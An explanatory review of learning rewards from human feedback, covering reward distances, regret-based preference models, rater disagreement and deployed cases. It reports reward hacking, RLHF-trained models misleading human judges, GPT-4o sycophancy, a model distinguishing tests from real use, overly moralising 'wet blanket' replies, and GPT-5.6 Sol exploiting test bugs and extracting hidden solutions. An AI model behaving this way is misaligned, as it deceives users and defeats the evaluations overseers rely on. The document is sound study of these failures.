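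Ensembles and pessimistic scoring have a better record. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which these methods reduced the harm, but the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking.

The evidence is mixed on whether fresh feedback prevents exploitation of the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation in Atari only when they froze the learned reward. When feedback continued, any drop in the score was temporary. Tien and colleagues kept adding comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour for 50 rounds, but the policies remained poor. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the studies used different tasks and different lengths of behaviour. Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, while Ibarz and colleagues compared clips of less than two seconds.

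Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their curve for reinforcement learning holds, fresh feedback should raise the final true score. Covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained for each, adds β × d × log k to the score from a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and the researchers didn't test it.

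### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training an agent for every candidate reward is slow, and the agent may do badly for reasons of its own. A reward distance avoids this by comparing the learned reward with the true one directly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of states and actions:

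distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves ρ unchanged. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

The result depends on which states the researcher chooses. In the example of the shuttle that should halt at 100 metres, the true and learned rewards have a correlation of 1 over positions before the stop, so the distance between them is 0 (leaving the shaping step aside). Over positions beyond the stop, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

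Tien and colleagues found less extreme versions of this reversal. They measured the EPIC distance from the true reward twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on states and actions from the agent's later training:

| Learned reward | Distance on reward model's data | Distance on agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| From noisy answers | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| From perfect answers | 0.17 | 0.13 |
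| Larger network | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Smaller network | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Some relevant inputs missing | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Noisy answers and the larger network appear to produce better rewards when measured on the reward model's training data, but they produce worse ones when measured on the agent's data. There, the larger network's reward is no closer to the true reward than an unrelated reward would be. When relevant inputs were missing, the distance on the training data correctly indicated a problem, because the learned reward was already poor on that data.

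Later distances include the STARC metrics, which Skalse and Abate used in their proofs, and DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues introduced in 2022. DARD uses the environment's dynamics to avoid comparing rewards on nearly impossible movements. Tien and colleagues suggested DARD as an alternative to EPIC but didn't test it.

To measure the distance on the states that matter, a researcher has to know where the trained agent will go, and that usually means training it. Outside a simulation there is also no true reward to compare with. A shuttle company could still measure the distance between two learned rewards. A large distance would show that at least one of them is wrong, but a small distance would not prove either one right, because two rewards learned from the same rides could both give the shuttle a higher score for driving past its stop.

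## Experiments on how people give feedback

Most reward-learning methods assume that people's answers depend only on the total reward of each option, apart from random slips. Suppose a passenger watches clips of two rides and picks the one with a jolt, although the smooth one has the higher reward. Her answer could have any of these causes:

| Cause | Example | Effect of collecting more answers |
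|---|---|---|
| Random error | She clicks the wrong button | Slips cancel out |
| Systematic bias | Like most viewers, she judges a clip by its last second | The shared habit remains |
| Genuine disagreement | She minds delays more than other passengers do | The average settles on a mixture of views |
| Misleading output | The camera angle hides the jolt | Other viewers miss it too |

The learner receives the same answer in all four cases, but more answers of the same kind correct only random error.

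### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far it departs from the best possible decisions, instead of by its total reward. If actions have predictable effects, a segment's regret is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the best return obtainable from a state. The formula for choices stays the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that lower regret takes the place of higher return:

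P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of second − regret of first)))

Their example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5. The first car could still have stopped safely when its clip began, while the second could not have avoided the scrape:

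| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 0 | −5 |
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| V(end) | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

A person who adds up rewards would prefer the first clip 99% of the time, because it contains no penalty. Under the regret model, a person would almost always prefer the second.

If actions have random effects, the regret model compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't count. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision under this model even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. When effects are predictable, the two models predict the same preference between two complete rides from the same starting point. They differ mainly for short clips,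 which reward learners usually show people.

### What regret-based answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people answer according to regret, unlimited answers about all segments of a given length determine which policies are optimal. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so these segments rank highest and together identify the optimal actions in each state. The proof holds whether or not people make random errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned reward ranks suboptimal policies correctly.

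The older model lacks this guarantee in three cases:

- People never make mistakes. Their answers then can't show whether the shuttle's risky shortcut is worth taking. Under the regret model, a person prefers the shortcut to the normal route if it is the better gamble, even in a clip where the shuttle gets stuck.
- Rides can vary in length. The answers then can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Under the regret model, they can. If driving earned points instead of costing them, arriving early would be a mistake.
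- Each segment is a single step. The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, so the designer has to guess it. Regret depends on the discount factor even for one step, because it includes the value of what follows.

These results describe what people's answers would reveal if they followed each model. Whether people do follow either model is a question for experiments.

### The delivery experiment

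Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the cost of a move by a dollar. Because the researchers had set the reward and taught it to participants, they could calculate the return and regret of every clip.

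Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on answers held back from fitting, compared with 0.62 for the older model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model described people's answers better than the older model did, but neither predicted individual answers well.

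Even among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which the older model can't explain.

The researchers learned rewards from subsets of the answers and compared the resulting policies. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help the older model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

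To use the regret model, the learner needs to know the best return obtainable from each state under a candidate reward, which requires solving a planning problem. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using a set of policies prepared in advance. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues made the grid difficult enough that participants often couldn't tell which route was best, and the regret model still fitted better.

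### Why the wrong model often works

According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, if people judge by regret, a learner that assumes they add up rewards learns an estimate of the optimal advantage. This is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in that state. Suppose the shuttle loses a point for each step until it arrives. A step towards the stop has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2, because the shuttle loses one point for that step and another for the step back.

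An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still behaves optimally if they are exact. The highest possible total is 0, and the agent gets it only by taking a best action at every step. This may explain why the standard method works well even though it describes people poorly. The agent also doesn't need reinforcement learning, since it can pick the action with the highest number.

Errors in the estimate can be more harmful. If the best action on each of four streets around a block has a learned value of 0.1 instead of 0, the shuttle gains 0.4 points per lap and may never arrive. The learned values also reflect the road network that people had in mind. If a bridge closes, driving forward at the barrier may still have a learned value of 0, so the shuttle can wait there forever without penalty, whereas the true reward would deduct a point at every step.

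Developers often train a chatbot to maximise the learned score of each answer as if the conversation ended there. This ignores later turns if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for them.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three interventions, based on training or interface design, that aim to make people's answers fit the learner's model. One gives people the information they need to apply the model, but it is only a proof of concept because calculating that information requires the true reward. Another changes only the question people are asked. This moved answers towards the targeted model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

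Answers that fit a model are easier to interpret, but the choice of model still matters. For example, a passenger who learned to add up rewards perfectly would have to prefer the clip of the car speeding towards the wall.

### Do experts agree?

Even people who understand the task and judge carefully may give different answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected a reply to each from four language models. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

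The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from the things being rated:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that ratings differ only because the replies do. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 are good. The table shows five of the eight factors:

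| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The first factor concerns whether a reply makes the limits of an AI system clear. Less than 9% of the variation in its ratings came from differences between the replies. Disagreement also depended on the subject, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

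Interviews helped explain why the experts' scores differed. One psychiatrist, Expert C in the paper, gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply explicitly stated that it came from an AI system and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 92% of all replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

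### Why averaging does not settle a disagreement

Averaging would solve the problem if the ratings differed only through independent errors. The usual formula for the reliability of an average implies that 16 similar raters would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.087 to 0.60. But a reliable average may not match anyone's judgement. Where A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average is 3, which neither considers right. A panel with two people like A and one like C would average 3.3, and the reverse would average 2.7. Adding raters in the same proportions makes the average more stable but doesn't show which proportions are right.

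Some of this disagreement might disappear if the raters were asked different questions. If one rater always scores 2 points lower than another, both would still give the same answer in a pairwise comparison. The study didn't collect comparisons, so it doesn't show how well the raters would have agreed on them. A stricter rubric that required an explicit disclaimer would probably also have improved agreement on boundaries, but the person who wrote it, rather than the psychiatrists, would then have decided whether a disclaimer was needed.

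The study shows that shared training and instructions don't guarantee agreement, but three raters are too few to establish how common each view is among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve disagreement, which leaves developers to choose a rule for combining the views.

### Eight people rating robots

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate clips of simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, a robot arm that has to reach a target, and six rated Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the environment's built-in reward.

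These differences aren't necessarily errors. The instructions for Reacher were to favour slow, controlled movement and time spent near the target, and participants may have weighed these differently from the built-in formula. The study didn't separately measure what each person wanted, so its results can't distinguish a careless rating from a different preference.

The researchers trained a separate reward function on 100 ratings from each person, which avoided mixing different people's rating scales. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises differences between this ranking and the order of the person's ratings. R4 uses only the order of the levels, while an earlier method also assumes fixed boundaries between them.

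| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −28 | −45 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

R4 was significantly better in both tasks, and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. However, the Reacher clips that people rated had an average return of −13, so the agents trained with R4 scored lower on the built-in reward than much of the behaviour in their data.

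### Close calls and hidden differences

An even split between two options can mean that they are equally good, or that most people failed to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with

log odds of choosing the first option = default + attention × true difference

Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the first option to the probability of choosing the second. The default covers influences such as a preference for familiar formats. Attention multiplies the difference between the options and can vary from one comparison to the next. A difference of 10 points with an attention of 0.1 produces the same answers as a difference of 1 point with an attention of 1, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether there was a large difference that got little attention or just a small difference.

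Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. The following example uses Xing's numbers for three rides worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The worst ride has an obvious fault that the middle one lacks, while the best ride's advantages are hard to notice:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | People who choose the better ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Best and worst | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
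| Middle and worst | 1 | 2 | 88% |

In every pair, most answers favor the better ride. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for the best ride, 1.11 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The middle ride ranks first because it wins 64% of its comparisons on average, compared with 60% for the best ride. Collecting more answers would only make the learner more confident in this wrong order.

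Low attention also makes answers less informative. Suppose a learner must identify the better of two rides that differ by 1 point, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that it needs at least four answers if attention is 1, and at least 325 if attention is 0.1. Having people compare fewer pairs more carefully could therefore be more useful than collecting many quick answers.

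Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. If every model had a single score, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons would sum to zero, apart from random variation. The part of the data that broke this rule was 4.2%, a statistically significant excess over the 2.5% expected by chance. However, a single score per model fitted the votes closely, and the excess was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling different prompts and people could also have caused the excess.

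A second dataset recorded response times as 25 people chose, over 31,854 trials, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The relationship between the true difference in closeness and people's choices was six times as strong for some people as for others. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times provided information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

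Annotation companies could easily record these response times, but they may be less useful when faults are hidden. A person who doesn't notice a subtle error in a chatbot's answer might choose it quickly and confidently. In the experiment with bars, by contrast, everything relevant was visible on the screen.

### When training makes errors more convincing

Training on people's approval can also change the behaviour they have to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard procedure for learning from human feedback, then tested them on difficult questions (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers checked their decisions against known answers.

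After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

Approval can rise without any improvement in the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers both before and after training. People accept 45 of the right answers each time, but the number of wrong answers they accept rises from 20 to 30. Approval increases from 65% to 75%, and a developer who relied on it would conclude that the model had improved.

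In their flattery experiments, Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to take people's side. Wen and colleagues gave no instruction to mislead anyone, and they call the effect unintended. The model doesn't need to intend it either, because training reinforces whatever earns approval, including features that make a wrong answer look right.

Asking more people to judge under the same conditions wouldn't remove this error, since a convincing mistake can fool most of them. More time or better tools might help. The experiment limited people's time, so it doesn't show how many of these errors they would find in a thorough check.

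### Asking more specific questions

People have to combine several judgements to answer a single question about which option is better. In one task, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. People may find it hard to choose between an attempt that uses the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and one that uses the spatula but drops the toast.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and compare two attempts at a task on each. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as an input and scores an attempt on it. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores on every quality. To get good behaviour, the user gives the policy high scores as input.

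For the toast task, the researchers collected 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 descriptions of qualities. Each judgement took roughly half as long as an overall preference, because people could answer several questions after watching one pair. But people made about five judgements per pair, so each pair must have taken more than twice as long as it would have with one overall preference.

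The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. On average, it performed 38 percentage points better than the next-best method. They ran 20 trials per method, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points. A 38-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

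The simulated tasks provide more detail. Throughput measures how quickly the robot completes the task successfully:

| Method | Arranging objects, success | Right peg, throughput | Left peg, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform preferences | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall preferences, same number of answers | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
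| Freeform reward, scores averaged | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Imitation only | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |

In the object task, the advantage over the same number of overall preferences could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 9 and 6 points. The advantage is clear in the peg tasks, where the robot has to put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations for the right peg were all slow, but the policy learned a fast way to put the nut there by combining the separate scores for speed and choice of peg. The same policy could switch to the left peg without retraining.

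The gain may come as much from the policy as from the questions. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from their own reward model and trained a policy in a different way, success in the object task fell to 18%. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the averaging caused.

Asking about each quality separately can reveal why people disagree. Two passengers may agree that one ride is faster and the other smoother, and differ only in which quality they care about more. Somebody still has to choose the target for each quality, and people may still disagree on the separate questions. The three psychiatrists rated eight factors separately and disagreed most about one of them. A separate question about correctness helps only if the person answering can tell whether the output is correct.

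## Learned rewards in deployed systems

Users of a product choose when to rate it, often while doing something else, unlike participants in an experiment, who answer the questions researchers ask. A company that trains on these ratings changes the product for everyone. OpenAI has published two accounts of a case in which training on user ratings appears to have gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

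OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

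OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

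Changing the weights on the reward signals can change which answer scores higher, even when the signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on thumbs, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points.

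OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The company went ahead with the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so a good A/B result was weak evidence that the new reward was right, because a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also have passed.

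### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and when it reversed the update, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal, and the rollback can't isolate that signal's effect because it removed all the changes together.

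The accounts also leave it unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs feedback as a reward before this update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the thumbs reward as something the update had introduced. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who takes the later account to mean that this was the first reward based on thumbs feedback. He considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

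Other evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers more highly. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the people affected initially rated these conversations positively. A thumbs-up records how someone felt when they clicked, so a reward learned from it would have been high for these conversations.

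After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. In its April account, it said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than immediate approval but harder to learn from, because if a user is unhappy after a month, the company has to work out which of perhaps a hundred answers caused the problem.

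In this case, deployment revealed a failure that every formal test had missed. It can also reveal rare failures that a test would probably miss. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so at one conversation each there would be about 5,000 such replies a week. But the records of those conversations contain clicks and complaints, not the true reward, so OpenAI couldn't calculate regret as an experimenter can in a simulation.

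### Where the rewards come from now

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI directly penalized sycophancy in training by scoring the model's answers to realistic conversations and using the score as a reward signal. ChatGPT also used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, how often users preferred its responses, and when they switched models themselves.

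Newer documents give little detail about the sources of reward. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning but doesn't say what produces the rewards. The overview mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning. Neither passage specifies how much of the reward comes from people's preferences.

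One direction in the field is to add rubrics, which are written criteria for judging an answer, to reward models. *C2* (2026) does this while still defining reward models as learned proxies for human preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how a system can learn rubrics for questions whose answers nobody can check. One model reads the prompt and writes criteria, such as factual correctness and tone. Another reads the criteria and two answers, reasons about them, and predicts which answer people preferred. Training rewards correct predictions.

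This method still judges rubrics against human preferences, so faults in those preferences can pass into the rubric. If people who ask about their business plans tend to choose the answer with more praise, a criterion such as "is encouraging" will help predict their choices. But a developer can read that criterion and object to it, which is harder with a single score from a neural network. *C2* warns that most current approaches assume rubrics are correct and overlook the risk that they are incomplete or misleading. Both papers propose research methods, so they don't show what companies use in production.

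### Has flattery fallen?

The companies' own figures suggest that it has:

| Measurement | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed test conversations | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5, fast version: 0.052 | −64% |
| OpenAI, fixed test conversations | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5, reasoning version: 0.040 | −72% |
| OpenAI, live use by free users | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | −69% |
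| OpenAI, live use by paid users | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | −75% |
| Anthropic, difficult conversations about relationships | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | About −50% |

OpenAI calls its live figures preliminary. They come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests, so they are more informative about ordinary use than the fixed conversations. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and it doesn't say in the system card whether the same grader produced the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that grader.

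Anthropic has published a sycophancy rate for Claude in live use as well as results from a stress test. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and identified 37,657 in which people asked for personal guidance (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

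The halving between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 comes from the stress test. Anthropic gave the models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and graded how the models continued them. The result shows progress on known failures, but the change in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

Reducing flattery can also go too far, and a test that counts only flattery would not detect this. Anthropic therefore also tracks "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more wet-blanket responses. It also says the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far, but this ability is a reason to check test results against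 live conversations.

Outside researchers have found that sycophancy continues, though with some improvement. Besides their experiments on trust, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where the community had judged that person in the wrong, and in 47% of 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions. These averages cover models from several companies at one time, so they don't show a trend.

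Tests with vulnerable users point to progress since GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a study involving City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) argues that the safer models in its tests set a standard developers should now have to meet. Reinforcing delusions is a narrower and more serious problem than everyday flattery, so a model could improve on one more than on the other.

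Outside tests may also examine something different from what the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the ordinary chat interface and others through the API, which software developers use. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations, and the results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API. Researchers rarely test the chat interface, and a good result through the API may not apply to someone using the ChatGPT app.

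Companies also decide which measurements to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. Its contents list has no heading for sycophancy, although the GPT-5 card had a section on it. *GPT-5.6* does report on emotional reliance and self-harm in long simulated conversations. The share of acceptable messages about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during live testing and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The reverse happened in April 2025, when offline tests missed a problem that appeared in live use.

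Commercial incentives make outside measurement more important. Cheng and colleagues, quoted in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), warn that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement. On the available evidence, recent models flatter less than GPT-4o did in several kinds of test, but estimates of how much less they flatter in everyday use come mainly from the companies themselves.

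### Failures with other causes

Models can also exploit scores that were not learned from people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. This was a failure of automatic scoring, and asking people for more careful preferences would not fix a test that a program can pass without doing the task.

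Sometimes a company's account doesn't identify the source of the reward. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of this behavior to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

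The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The company applied this reward only when the personality was switched on, but the words also spread to answers without it. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which could reinforce the pattern. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so mentions of goblins returned in that model.

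The investigation gives stronger evidence about cause than the GPT-4o accounts, because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same task with and without the words. It shows that a small bias in a reward can spread beyond the setting where developers apply it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it learned the Nerdy reward from human ratings or had a model grade answers against written instructions, so the case can't count as a failure of learning from people.

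### Vehicles and buildings

Field evidence for a shuttle or an office would have to come from people who use it day to day while it runs on the learned reward. Awalgaonkar et al. came close by testing their method on real occupants, but they measured how quickly it settled on a temperature, not whether people were more comfortable after several months than with an ordinary thermostat. Tekler et al. and Mo et al. ran their controllers only in simulation.

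A shuttle operator could run a fairer test by choosing at random each day between the learned reward and the old one, over enough weeks to cover different weather and traffic. Riders shouldn't know which one is in use. The operator would also need to survey a random sample of riders about their comfort, because voluntary feedback can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 riders have an uncomfortable trip and half of them press a complaint button, while 3 of the other 90 press the approval button. Complaints then make up 5 of 8 responses, or 63%. If 6 contented riders respond instead of 3 because the screen is friendlier, the share falls to 45%, even though the rides are the same.

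If the shuttle learns from those buttons, the trial needs to measure success another way. Otherwise the operator would repeat the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test and reward the shuttle for getting more approval rather than for giving better rides. Answers from randomly chosen riders would help, as would records of hard braking, journey times and interventions by the safety operator.
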